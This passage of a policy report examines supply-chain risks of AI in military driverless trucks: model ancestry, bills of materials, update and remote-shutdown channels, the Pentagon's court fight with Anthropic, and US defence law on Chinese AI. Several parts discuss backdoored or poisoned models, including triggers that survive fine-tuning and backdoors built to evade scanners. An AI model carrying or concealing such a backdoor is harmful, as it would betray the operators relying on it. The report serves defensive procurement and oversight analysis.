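Neither method can trace a model's ancestry by itself. NVIDIA trained its model from Alibaba's weights, but training changed the weights, so the hash of NVIDIA's model looks unrelated to the hash of Alibaba's. Converting the model for the onboard chip produces a third hash. The only link between these hashes is a statement by whoever did the work, such as "we trained this model from Alibaba's weights with these data". Signing the statement makes its author accountable for it but doesn't guarantee that it's true.

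An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software behind a system. The two best-known formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and data, although a supplier can leave many of them blank. The list records the supplier's claims but doesn't prove them. It is more useful when each entry has a hash and a signature, because the buyer can then ask for the listed file and check that it is the right one.

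A bill of materials may be most useful after delivery. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in Qwen3-VL-8B, and an army owns 2,000 vehicles from six suppliers. If the army had a complete bill of materials for each vehicle, it could find the affected ones by searching a database. Otherwise, it would have to ask each supplier, who might have to ask another supplier, while the vehicles either kept driving or stood idle.

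### How complete the records are

The public records for NVIDIA's models fall well short of a complete bill of materials. The Cosmos 3 model card reports 393 dataset entries but names only 11. It lists the AgiBot data as private, while the technical report describes all the robot data as open-source. An inspector can download an open dataset but has to ask permission to see a private one.

The model cards for Cosmos-Reason1 and Cosmos-Reason2-8B list "Yes" under whether provenance exists for all training datasets. NVIDIA may well hold those records, but this answer gives an outsider nothing to check. The Alpamayo 1.5 card lists 17 public datasets but gives only totals for the company's internal driving data. Nobody seems to have read that card closely before publication, because it still contains a note reminding someone to update a number "when have 10B model" and not to publish. The test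 scores just before the note may therefore belong to a different version of the model.

Reassuring labels on a download page can also mislead. On Hugging Face, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1-7B* has a history of 18 changes by four contributors, a "verified" mark beside the latest change, and "Safe" labels beside individual files, including the text of the model card. The mark concerns the signature on a change, and the labels mean that scanners found no malicious code, but neither these nor the change history show how the model would behave on a road.

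These cards come from one company, so they can't show how complete such records are across the industry. NVIDIA also publishes its weights and a long technical report, whereas a supplier of closed software may publish neither. A defence customer could demand fuller records in its contract.

An engineer with the weights can check some claims about a model's ancestry without trusting the model card. The Hugging Face page for Cosmos-Reason1 carries a tag for the Qwen2.5 design, and Jetson AI Lab's instructions for Cosmos-Reason2 use a setting made for Qwen 3. These details only suggest ancestry, because an unrelated model could use the same design. Comparing the weights with those in Alibaba's file would give stronger evidence, because two models that started from different random numbers should not have closely matching weights, even if they have the same design. This comparison requires both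 files and can't detect distillation, which copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights.

### Dependence runs both ways

China's armed forces also use the other side's technology. In 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* carried its findings. That February, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it says can perform combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. The P60 uses AI from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer discussed at the House hearing. The report doesn't specify whether DeepSeek's model steers the vehicle or does something simpler, such as interpreting orders.

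Many researchers behind Chinese military AI cite American chips. Over two years, academics at the army's National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned NVIDIA's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 a university of the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, filed a patent for a target-detection system and stated that it had trained the model on A100s.

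Patent counts are a rough measure because one application may involve a single chip or a thousand. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, or whether the institutions had bought the chips before September 2022, when Washington banned their export to China. Its report also does not show that the P60 contains an American chip. An NVIDIA spokesman replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Sunny Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found that more Chinese military contractors were claiming to use only domestic hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this.

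Depending on Chinese models carries different risks from depending on American chips. An American company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using its copy if Alibaba stops publishing new versions, but a Chinese laboratory can't copy an A100, so export controls can limit its supply. However, it is easier to test whether a chip calculates correctly than to find out everything a set of weights has learned. American developers therefore face less risk from a cut in supply, but more from undetected behavior in the models they have already downloaded.

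### Is national origin a good guide to trust?

A supplier's country of origin is evidence about its motives and the pressure its government can apply. Chinese law lets the state secretly demand help from suppliers, and an American buyer would have little chance of suing one over a hidden backdoor. If a buyer has two equally good models and can't inspect either, it is sensible to choose the one from an allied country.

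Its value depends on how good the other checks are. Suppose 1 percent of models from a rival country contain a backdoor, compared with 0.1 percent of domestic ones. If a scan catches a share d of backdoors and raises no false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean scan still has one is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p),

where p is the chance before the scan. With d at 88 percent, Microsoft's detection rate for its simpler backdoors, the foreign model's risk falls to about 0.12 percent, close to that of an unscanned domestic model. But a capable state would try to design a backdoor that the scanner misses. If d were only 20 percent, the risk would still be about 0.8 percent, and origin would remain a much better guide than the scan. Nobody knows the true starting percentages, so the example shows only how the two kinds of evidence interact.

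A buyer first has to decide whether a model's origin means the nationality of its developer or the source of its weights. Alpamayo 2 Super has an American developer, but its base model descends from Alibaba's weights. It would pass a rule based on the developer's nationality and fail a rule against any Chinese ancestry, which the buyer could enforce only by tracing the model through two model cards and a technical report.

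An attacker can use a poisoned public dataset or a dishonest employee to reach an American developer, so a product's origin doesn't protect against either. Origin is also a poor guide to workmanship, as the flaws in both Unitree's and Ghost Robotics' robots suggest. Open weights make it harder still to compare models by origin, because an outsider can inspect and retrain an open Chinese model but may have to rely on the developer's claims about a closed American one.

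A supplier's nationality is better used to decide what to inspect most closely. An army could require a complete list of what each model was built from and who supplied it, then demand more testing and tighter limits on the vehicle wherever the list includes a supplier that a hostile government can compel. For a few uses, such as a missile carrier, it might reasonably exclude those suppliers altogether, because current inspection methods can't rule out a well-hidden trigger. It would still need the full list to identify those suppliers.

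## Who can change or disable the software after delivery?

Suppliers often update a truck's driving software after delivery, and each update can change how the truck behaves. A buyer who has traced every model and sensor in the truck and tested it for months may still not know what software it will run next year. The connection that carries the updates may also let someone stop the truck remotely.

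### How an update reaches a vehicle

To update a truck's software, programmers change the source code or engineers retrain a model, and an automated system builds the result into files that the truck's computers can run. The supplier signs the files with a secret key and usually puts them on a server, from which the trucks download them over a mobile or satellite link. Each truck checks the signature against a public key stored on board and rejects any file whose signature doesn't match.

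A well-designed truck installs an update only while parked. It writes the new version to the spare of its two storage areas and restarts from there. If the new version fails its start-up checks, the truck rolls back to the old one. This creates a risk, because an old version can have a valid signature but also a known flaw. Many devices therefore store the lowest version number they will accept. If an operator raises that number too soon, the truck can no longer roll back, so it is better to wait until the new version has worked across the fleet.

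| Step | Supplier | Intruder | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Adds a hidden function or a tampered model | Alters the files before the supplier signs them | Orders the supplier to add a function |
| Sign | Approves a harmful file | Steals the key | Demands the key or a signature |
| Distribute | Sends one customer a different version | Blocks the server, so known flaws stay open | Bans updates to a foreign customer |
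| Install | Installs without the operator's consent | Starts an installation at a bad moment | Orders an update that disables the trucks |
| Roll back | Removes the old version | Restores a version with a known flaw | Tells the supplier to withhold the old version |

Signatures do not protect against tampering during the build. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers altered the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, which then signed the compromised software and sent it to thousands of customers as a normal update.

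An army could require a second signature, made with its own key, before a truck accepts any file. Neither the supplier nor a government that controlled it could then change the software without the army's approval. The army would still have to decide whether to sign, and inspecting a new set of weights would involve all the difficulties described earlier.

A supplier can stop a vehicle that already has a remote shutdown command without sending it an update. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian soldiers had taken farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked it remotely. An army might want to disable trucks the enemy captures in the same way, but anyone who gained access to the command could also disable trucks the army still had.

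If the trucks have no connection for updates, a technician has to bring new software to the depot and plug into each one. To change the software, an outsider then needs access to a truck, the technician's laptop or the update file, and the supplier can't install anything unannounced. But the technician may still install a file that someone tampered with during the build, and an infected laptop could carry malware from truck to truck. Updating by hand is also slow. At half an hour each, 2,000 trucks would take 1,000 hours of work, or more than six days for 20 technicians working eight hours a day, not counting the time to reach trucks at the front.

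### The test of two buses inside a mountain

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, compared a connected electric bus with an unconnected one inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. The connected bus was a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The VDL bus can't receive updates over the air, so changing its software requires a physical connection, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*.

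Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. The system controlling the battery and power supply was accessible over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, but the provider has since fixed them. The bus's cameras had no internet connection, so Ruter saw no risk of them transmitting images.

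Ruter did not report that Yutong or Ruter's own testers had ever stopped a bus this way, and it did not claim that anyone could steer one remotely. Its comparison with a Dutch bus also did not show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the Dutch bus was older and had no remote updates. A new European bus with the same kind of connection would have been a better comparison.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. It also said it stores data from vehicles in the EU on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

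The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cutting the power would stop a bus without giving anyone control of its steering, and a company can promise to ask for approval even if its equipment doesn't require that approval. A useful test would be to send the bus a validly signed update that the operator had refused and see whether the bus installed it, but neither account describes such a test.

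Ruter also found that the bus's systems were loosely connected, with a single route from outside to the critical functions. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) takes this as a sign that nobody had tried to hide a way of disabling the bus. Ruter concludes that the bus is easy to isolate. It is adding a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that staff can examine updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls and tightening its purchasing requirements. Ruter warns that the next generation of buses will be more integrated and harder to secure.

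In February 2026, Poland's General Staff cited a different risk, that the digital systems in Chinese-made cars could collect sensitive data without control. It barred the cars from military sites and told personnel not to connect their official phones to the cars' entertainment systems. The ban keeps the cars' sensors out of bases, but it doesn't stop anyone from disabling a connected truck on the public road outside.

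### Known flaws or untested software

Ruter plans to hold back updates for inspection, which also delays fixes. A truck that is never updated keeps every flaw it had on delivery, as Unitree's unpatched Go1 robot dogs did. Installing updates provides the fixes, but the truck then runs software that differs from the version that passed the tests.

The failure-rate limit calculated earlier from 10,000 clean runs applies only to the software version that made those runs. If an update changes 20 lines of ordinary code, engineers can read them and work out which functions to test again. But after a model is retrained, comparing the old and new weights reveals little about which roads or objects the truck will handle differently.

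Testing also takes time. If someone finds a serious flaw every 90 days and the army needs 30 days to test each repair, its trucks spend a third of the year with a known flaw. The danger may grow during those 30 days if the military truck shares software with commercial ones, because the supplier may send the repair to freight companies at once, and an enemy who obtains the old and repaired versions can compare them to find the flaw.

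Skipping the tests is also risky, because one bad update can reach every vehicle on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them could not download the fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

A staged release limits this risk. An army with 100 trucks might update five first and watch them. After 300 runs without a failure, the earlier formula would put the new version's failure rate below about 1 percent. That many runs would catch a common fault before it reaches the other 95 trucks, but could easily miss a backdoor.

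Different parts of the truck can also have different update rules. Security fixes for the radio software might be released within days, while a new driving model would be released only after full testing. The small controller that limits how fast and where the truck can drive should be changed rarely, and only by hand with the army's approval. If a supplier could rewrite both the model and the controller remotely, it could remove the limits that protect the army from a bad model.

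### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An army that approves every update still depends on its supplier to write the next one. In 2026 the Department of Defense and the American company Anthropic fought in court over how much power this dependence gives a supplier. The case concerned Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, not vehicles or driving software.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company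 a supply-chain risk. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

The department argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction.

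Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and could not see what users typed. A deployed Claude model stays the same until Anthropic supplies a new one and the department and its cloud providers test and approve it. Anthropic said its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It also said Claude was not reliable enough for the prohibited uses, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

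The department's case changed during the lawsuit. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the department was arguing that its real concern was a "poisoned" new version, not access to deployed models.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it covers covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also wrote that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the stated concern was not specific to Anthropic. Her ruling left the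 department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. Its case concerned the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation under the law. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

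By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the department's version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited Anthropic's past refusals of government requests, although the company had since resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

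On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. The officials argued that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour and would discourage AI developers from adding safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

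The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026. Until it does, the designation Lin struck down remains blocked and the other remains in force. The department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on department work, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Supporters of the department see the vendor's control as a practical problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an AI supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. This concern applies even when the vendor acts in good faith. A model that refuses an order during a mission has failed its user, even if that possibility was stated in the contract. However, a buyer can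 read a disclosed restriction before signing and choose another product, which isn't possible with a hidden one.

The case shows that a buyer of driverless trucks can lose a domestic supplier without any sabotage or technical fault. The supplier may disagree with the army about permitted uses, or the government may ban it. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A truck maker that had built its driving software on a banned model might have a similar period to choose another model, retrain the software and test it again. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the same law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

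### The right to repair

An army would depend less on its suppliers if its own engineers, or another company, could inspect and change the software. American lawmakers have debated this as the "right to repair", a term usually associated with soldiers waiting for a manufacturer's technician to fix a broken machine. Both committee bills for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, included a version of it.

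The House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. It would give the government "government-purpose rights" by default in technical data, software and software documentation delivered under future defence contracts. These rights generally let the government change the software and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial sale. To grant fewer rights, a supplier would have to list each item and provide evidence that it had funded the item's development, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026).

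Goodlander argued that the current system prevents troops from repairing equipment on the battlefield and has cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, replied that companies would have to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon. He said many would stay away and the rest would charge more. His draft offered formal mediation of disputes over these rights. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who supported the amendment, called part of that draft a "loophole".

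Rogers's warning may be especially relevant to driverless trucks, because a company that sells the same software to freight hauliers has more to lose from sharing it than one that sells only to the army. Supporters answered that the department would pay a fair price and that trade-secret protection would remain. Jacobs added that government auditors had looked for cases of the government compromising a contractor's intellectual property and found none.

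The amendment's effect on a truck would depend on what the supplier delivers. Rights in delivered software don't help much if the contract calls only for finished files and not the source code. With a model's weights, army engineers could fine-tune the model, but they couldn't repeat its training without the data. Even with the legal right to repair the software, an army might be unable to install its changes if the truck accepts only files signed with the manufacturer's key.

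Letting more engineers or companies alter the software also increases the risk that one of them will introduce a mistake or a backdoor. An army could reduce this risk by letting many people inspect the software but only a few sign changes to it.

Congress had not settled the question by November 2026. It had left major right-to-repair reforms out of the previous defence bill, and Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal said in March that the Army had to be "very narrow" in what it asked for, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taking ‘More Refined’ Approach On Push For Right To Repair Reforms*. The House committee approved its bill 44 to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that, as negotiators worked on a final text, Rogers doubted it would include major reforms. Without such a law, an army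 that wants to change a truck's software has to negotiate for the rights, source code and signing keys in each contract, preferably before it buys the trucks.

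## What does American law forbid and require?

No single American statute sets security rules for driverless military vehicles. Congress has put separate bans and requirements into its annual defence acts, and the Commerce Department and the FCC have added their own rules. Each measure covers only some of a truck's parts.

The newest rules are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Four sections of the act bear directly on the AI in a truck. Section 1532 bans some Chinese AI. Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 order the Department of Defense to write policies, contract rules and tests, so their effect depends on what the department writes.

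### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 of the FY2026 NDAA gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. Contractors may not use it in their work on department contracts. The text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, limits the term to AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 percent of.

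An army truck is a department system, so a DeepSeek model may not drive it. The contractor ban also stops a haulage company from using DeepSeek to schedule deliveries of army cargo, but not from using it in work for other customers.

Section 1532 treats other Chinese developers differently. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as a supplier of AI models or applications that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is under unresolved control or influence from one of them, or appears on certain government lists. If the Secretary found that such a company's AI posed a risk to national security, he had to "consider" issuing guidance against it, but he did not have to issue any. Contractors must follow the guidance if he issues it. Without it, the section does not stop them from using the company's models.

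The two terms are easy to confuse, and several published summaries describe the ban too broadly. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a ban on AI from all four countries. *AI supply chain and security*, from the law firm Freshfields, also counts AI from companies based in those countries as "Covered AI". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) uses similarly broad wording. A contractor that relies on these summaries may give up every Chinese model, although the statute bans only those from one corporate family.

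The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for operational military activities or for "mission critical functions". A supply convoy could fit either of the last two. He must take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, but the section doesn't require him to tell Congress about a waiver.

Section 1532 also has no penalty of its own and no procedure for checking compliance, so enforcement would depend on ordinary contract law. The department could end a contract, and a company that knowingly made false claims to get paid could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. Neither is likely unless someone discovers which model the company used.

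The contractor ban in section 1532 may also have a gap. It applies to work "under a contract" with the department, whereas section 1513 covers companies with "a contract or other agreement". Several of the army's driverless vehicle projects use other transaction agreements, which are not ordinary procurement contracts, so a supplier could argue that Congress left them out of the ban. This would mainly help the supplier defend its own use of DeepSeek during development, because the department must still keep covered AI out of any truck it owns.

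### An American driving model built on Chinese weights

A model's origin can be hard to define. NVIDIA, an American company, trained the driving models described earlier, but some of their weights started as Alibaba's Qwen. Suppose an army supplier fine-tunes such a model for a truck.

Section 1532 does not ban Alibaba's models by default, because Alibaba is not DeepSeek or High Flyer, and nothing suggests that High Flyer funds it or owns a fifth of it. The Secretary could restrict the models through guidance, since Alibaba runs its AI business from China. A lawyer might dispute where Alibaba is "domiciled", because its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the Secretary could also rely on Chinese control or influence.

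The answer is much less clear if the supplier starts from DeepSeek's weights. The section covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek", but it doesn't define "successor" or "developed by" or mention fine-tuning.

The supplier's best argument is that, grammatically, "developed by" applies to the successor as well as to the original, so a successor would be DeepSeek's own next model, not one that an American company made from the old weights. The supplier could also point out that section 1513 of the same act expressly covers "model weights", while section 1532 does not mention them. The 2019 ban on Huawei equipment, which Freshfields compares with section 1532, covers any system that uses the equipment as a "substantial or essential component", but Congress did not use similar wording for models.

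The government could reply that the truck still contains what DeepSeek developed. The robot-arm experiments described earlier also showed that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. If brief fine-tuning made a DeepSeek model lawful, the ban would be easy to avoid.

DeepSeek's own models complicate any simple rule for who counts as a model's developer. Some of them are versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further. If the developer were whoever made the original weights, those would be Meta's models and a contractor could use them, which Congress can hardly have intended. If the developer were the last company to train the weights, any American company could turn a DeepSeek model into an American one by training it further. A court could avoid both results by treating everyone who trained the weights as a developer, but nothing in section 1532 requires that reading.

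The timing of the work also matters, because contractors may not "use" covered AI in performing a contract. A supplier that downloads DeepSeek's weights and fine-tunes them for an army project has probably broken the ban by doing so, even if the finished model does not count as covered AI. The supplier would have a better defence if it had done the same work two years earlier for a commercial truck.

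| How the supplier made the model | Result under section 1532, without a waiver |
|---|---|
| Used DeepSeek's weights unchanged | Banned |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights under an army contract | The fine-tuning is probably a banned use, and the status of the finished model is unclear |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights earlier, for a commercial product | Unclear |
| Fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen weights | Allowed, unless the Secretary's guidance restricts them |
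| Trained its own weights on captions that DeepSeek wrote | The model is probably allowed, but having DeepSeek write the captions under an army contract is probably a banned use |

The law's wording better supports the narrower reading, although the broader one fits its purpose better. A careful supplier would avoid DeepSeek's weights or get the department's written view before building on them. Its lawyers would still need accurate records of all the models from which its own was derived, so a model card that names only the most recent base model would not be enough.

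### Orders to write security rules

The other three sections apply to AI from any country, so they could address a domestic supplier's poisoned data or careless security, which a ban on DeepSeek can't.

Section 1512 required the Secretary to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect within 180 days. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must cover attacks such as model tampering, prompt injection and "model serialization attacks", which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The section does not name backdoors, but "model tampering" and "supply chain attacks" would normally include them.

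Section 1512 also requires a review of the department's existing practices and a report to the two armed services committees. The report must assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". To do this thoroughly, the reviewers would have to find out where Chinese models were already in use, including any that staff had installed without permission.

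Section 1513 is the most relevant to a truck maker because it leads to contract requirements. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework applies to source code, weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software. It must address insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The Secretary must then change the defence procurement rules, or take "other similar action", so that suppliers follow the framework.

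A supplier that kept its model weights on a poorly protected server could then break its contract even if no intruder had accessed them. The framework might also require the supplier to document the firms that filmed and labelled its road footage, since they are part of the data supply chain. But section 1513 doesn't expressly require an AI bill of materials, and it leaves the details to the department.

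The framework's requirements could be fairly light for a driverless truck, because it must give priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems that attackers are most likely to want. A large language model that analyses intelligence may rank well above a small model that recognises mud. The Secretary must also scale the requirements to the risk and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. A supplier could cite both provisions to ask for fewer checks.

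Section 1533 sets up a team under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a common method for assessing models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the method must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built their models. The Secretary must then use it to assess every "major artificial intelligence system".

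A driverless convoy might not count as a major system. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and either be part of an important information system or materially affect how such a system works. The definition also excludes systems used only for research, development or testing, so most of the army's current prototypes would not qualify. The Marine Corps has ordered about a dozen vehicles from Overland AI, which would need more than 40 users each to reach 500. The section doesn't explain whether a soldier who unloads a truck counts as a user, or whether the department should combine the users of all vehicles that run the same software. If it counts each small fleet separately, a driving model could avoid the mandatory assessment even though it is more dangerous than an office program with thousands of users.

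| Deadline | What the department had to do, or still has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team (section 1533) |
| 16 June 2026 | Put the AI security policy into effect (section 1512) and update Congress on the acquisition framework (section 1513) |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on its AI security practices (section 1512) |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the offices that will lead on different uses of AI (section 1533) |
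| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment method (section 1533) |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems (section 1533) |
| None | Finish the acquisition framework and change the contract rules (section 1513) |

The first three deadlines have passed, but the statute doesn't show whether the department met them, and much of the work could stay out of public view. The August report goes to two committees, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or the security policy. Briefings under section 1533 are due 30 days after each step is complete, so a late start also pushes back the briefing to Congress. New procurement rules should be easier to trace, because the government normally publishes them for comment.

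Section 1513 has the weakest timetable because Congress required the framework to include milestones but set no deadline for the framework itself. Until the department turns the framework into contract terms, section 1513 does not require truck makers to change anything.

*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that section 1513 closes a "dangerous gap" and will give vendors a commercial reason to build in security. The group lobbied for the provision, but its argument is reasonable, because a supplier that can lose an army contract over poor security has more reason to spend money on improving it. However, the incentive starts only when the requirements appear in contracts, and it will be weak if nobody checks that suppliers meet them.

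The act also directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states, as Lawfare notes. The guidance may help a truck maker secure its models, but guidance alone does not bind the company.

### LiDAR and the list of Chinese military companies

Section 164 of the fiscal 2025 defence act bars the Defence Department from buying or operating LiDAR from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as testing. The ban took effect on 30 June 2026 and covers Hesai's sensors. An American company can't avoid it by fitting a Hesai sensor to its own truck, because the army would be operating the sensor whenever it drove the truck.

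The department also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 act. Listing alone does not bar a company from doing business in the United States, but section 805 of the fiscal 2024 act stops the department from contracting directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027 it also restricts buying their goods and services through other suppliers. Section 805 exempts components, so by itself it would probably let the army buy an American truck with a Hesai sensor inside. The LiDAR ban closes this gap for one type of part.

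On 13 February 2026 the department posted an updated list that added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, then withdrew it the same day. The withdrawn version had no legal effect. Even a valid listing of Alibaba would not have banned an American model built on Qwen, such as NVIDIA's, because the contracting law applies to companies and their goods and services, and NVIDIA is a separate company. The listing would, however, have made Alibaba a "covered artificial intelligence company" under section 1532 without any argument about its incorporation in the Cayman Islands. The Secretary would still have had to issue guidance before contractors lost the use of Qwen.

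A truck maker has to trace more than LiDAR and AI. *FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide to the act by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists six more sections and a title that restrict purchases from, or dealings with, companies in China or the other three countries.

### The Commerce rule stops at 10,000 pounds

A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bans the sale of connected civilian vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian communications equipment or automated-driving software. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the equipment ban with model year 2030. Unlike Section 1532, the rule requires makers to declare each year that they comply. Violations can lead to fines or, if deliberate, prosecution.

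The rule covers only vehicles that weigh up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) when fully loaded. Most pickups and delivery vans are below this limit, but a loaded freight truck on an American interstate can weigh 80,000 pounds. The vehicles must also be built mainly for public roads, which excludes most small military robots. A heavy truck carrying army equipment to a port could therefore legally run Chinese driving software that would be illegal in a new family car.

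The Commerce Department said in 2025 that it would write a separate rule for trucks and buses. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved a proposed ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The ban might not have covered an American diesel truck with Chinese software.

For light vehicles, the Commerce rule treats fine-tuned models differently from section 1532. It covers software designed, developed or supplied by any company under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction, not just DeepSeek. But it exempts older software if no such company has altered it since 17 March 2026. An American carmaker that downloaded Qwen weights in 2025 and did all the later training itself could probably use this exemption, but one that started from a Qwen model Alibaba finished in the summer of 2026 could not.

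The rule also exempts open-source software, but only if the full human-readable source code is available, and a file of weights doesn't fit that description well. A company also loses the exemption if it changes open-source software for its own product and keeps the changes private. A carmaker that uses an open-weight model therefore can't be sure the exemption covers the model.

The rule does not ban Chinese LiDAR, because its equipment ban covers communications hardware and excludes sensors. A commercial freight truck can therefore carry a Hesai sensor, and its weight also exempts it from the rule. The Army cannot buy the same truck with that sensor.

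### Imported robots

The FCC's restrictions on imported robots, described earlier, define origin in yet another way. Mintz, an American law firm, explains in *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) that they depend on where a robot is made, regardless of the maker's nationality. A new robot from an American company's factory in Germany needs special approval, while one that a Chinese company builds in Ohio does not fall under this listing. The Department of Defense has been granting approvals in batches since September.

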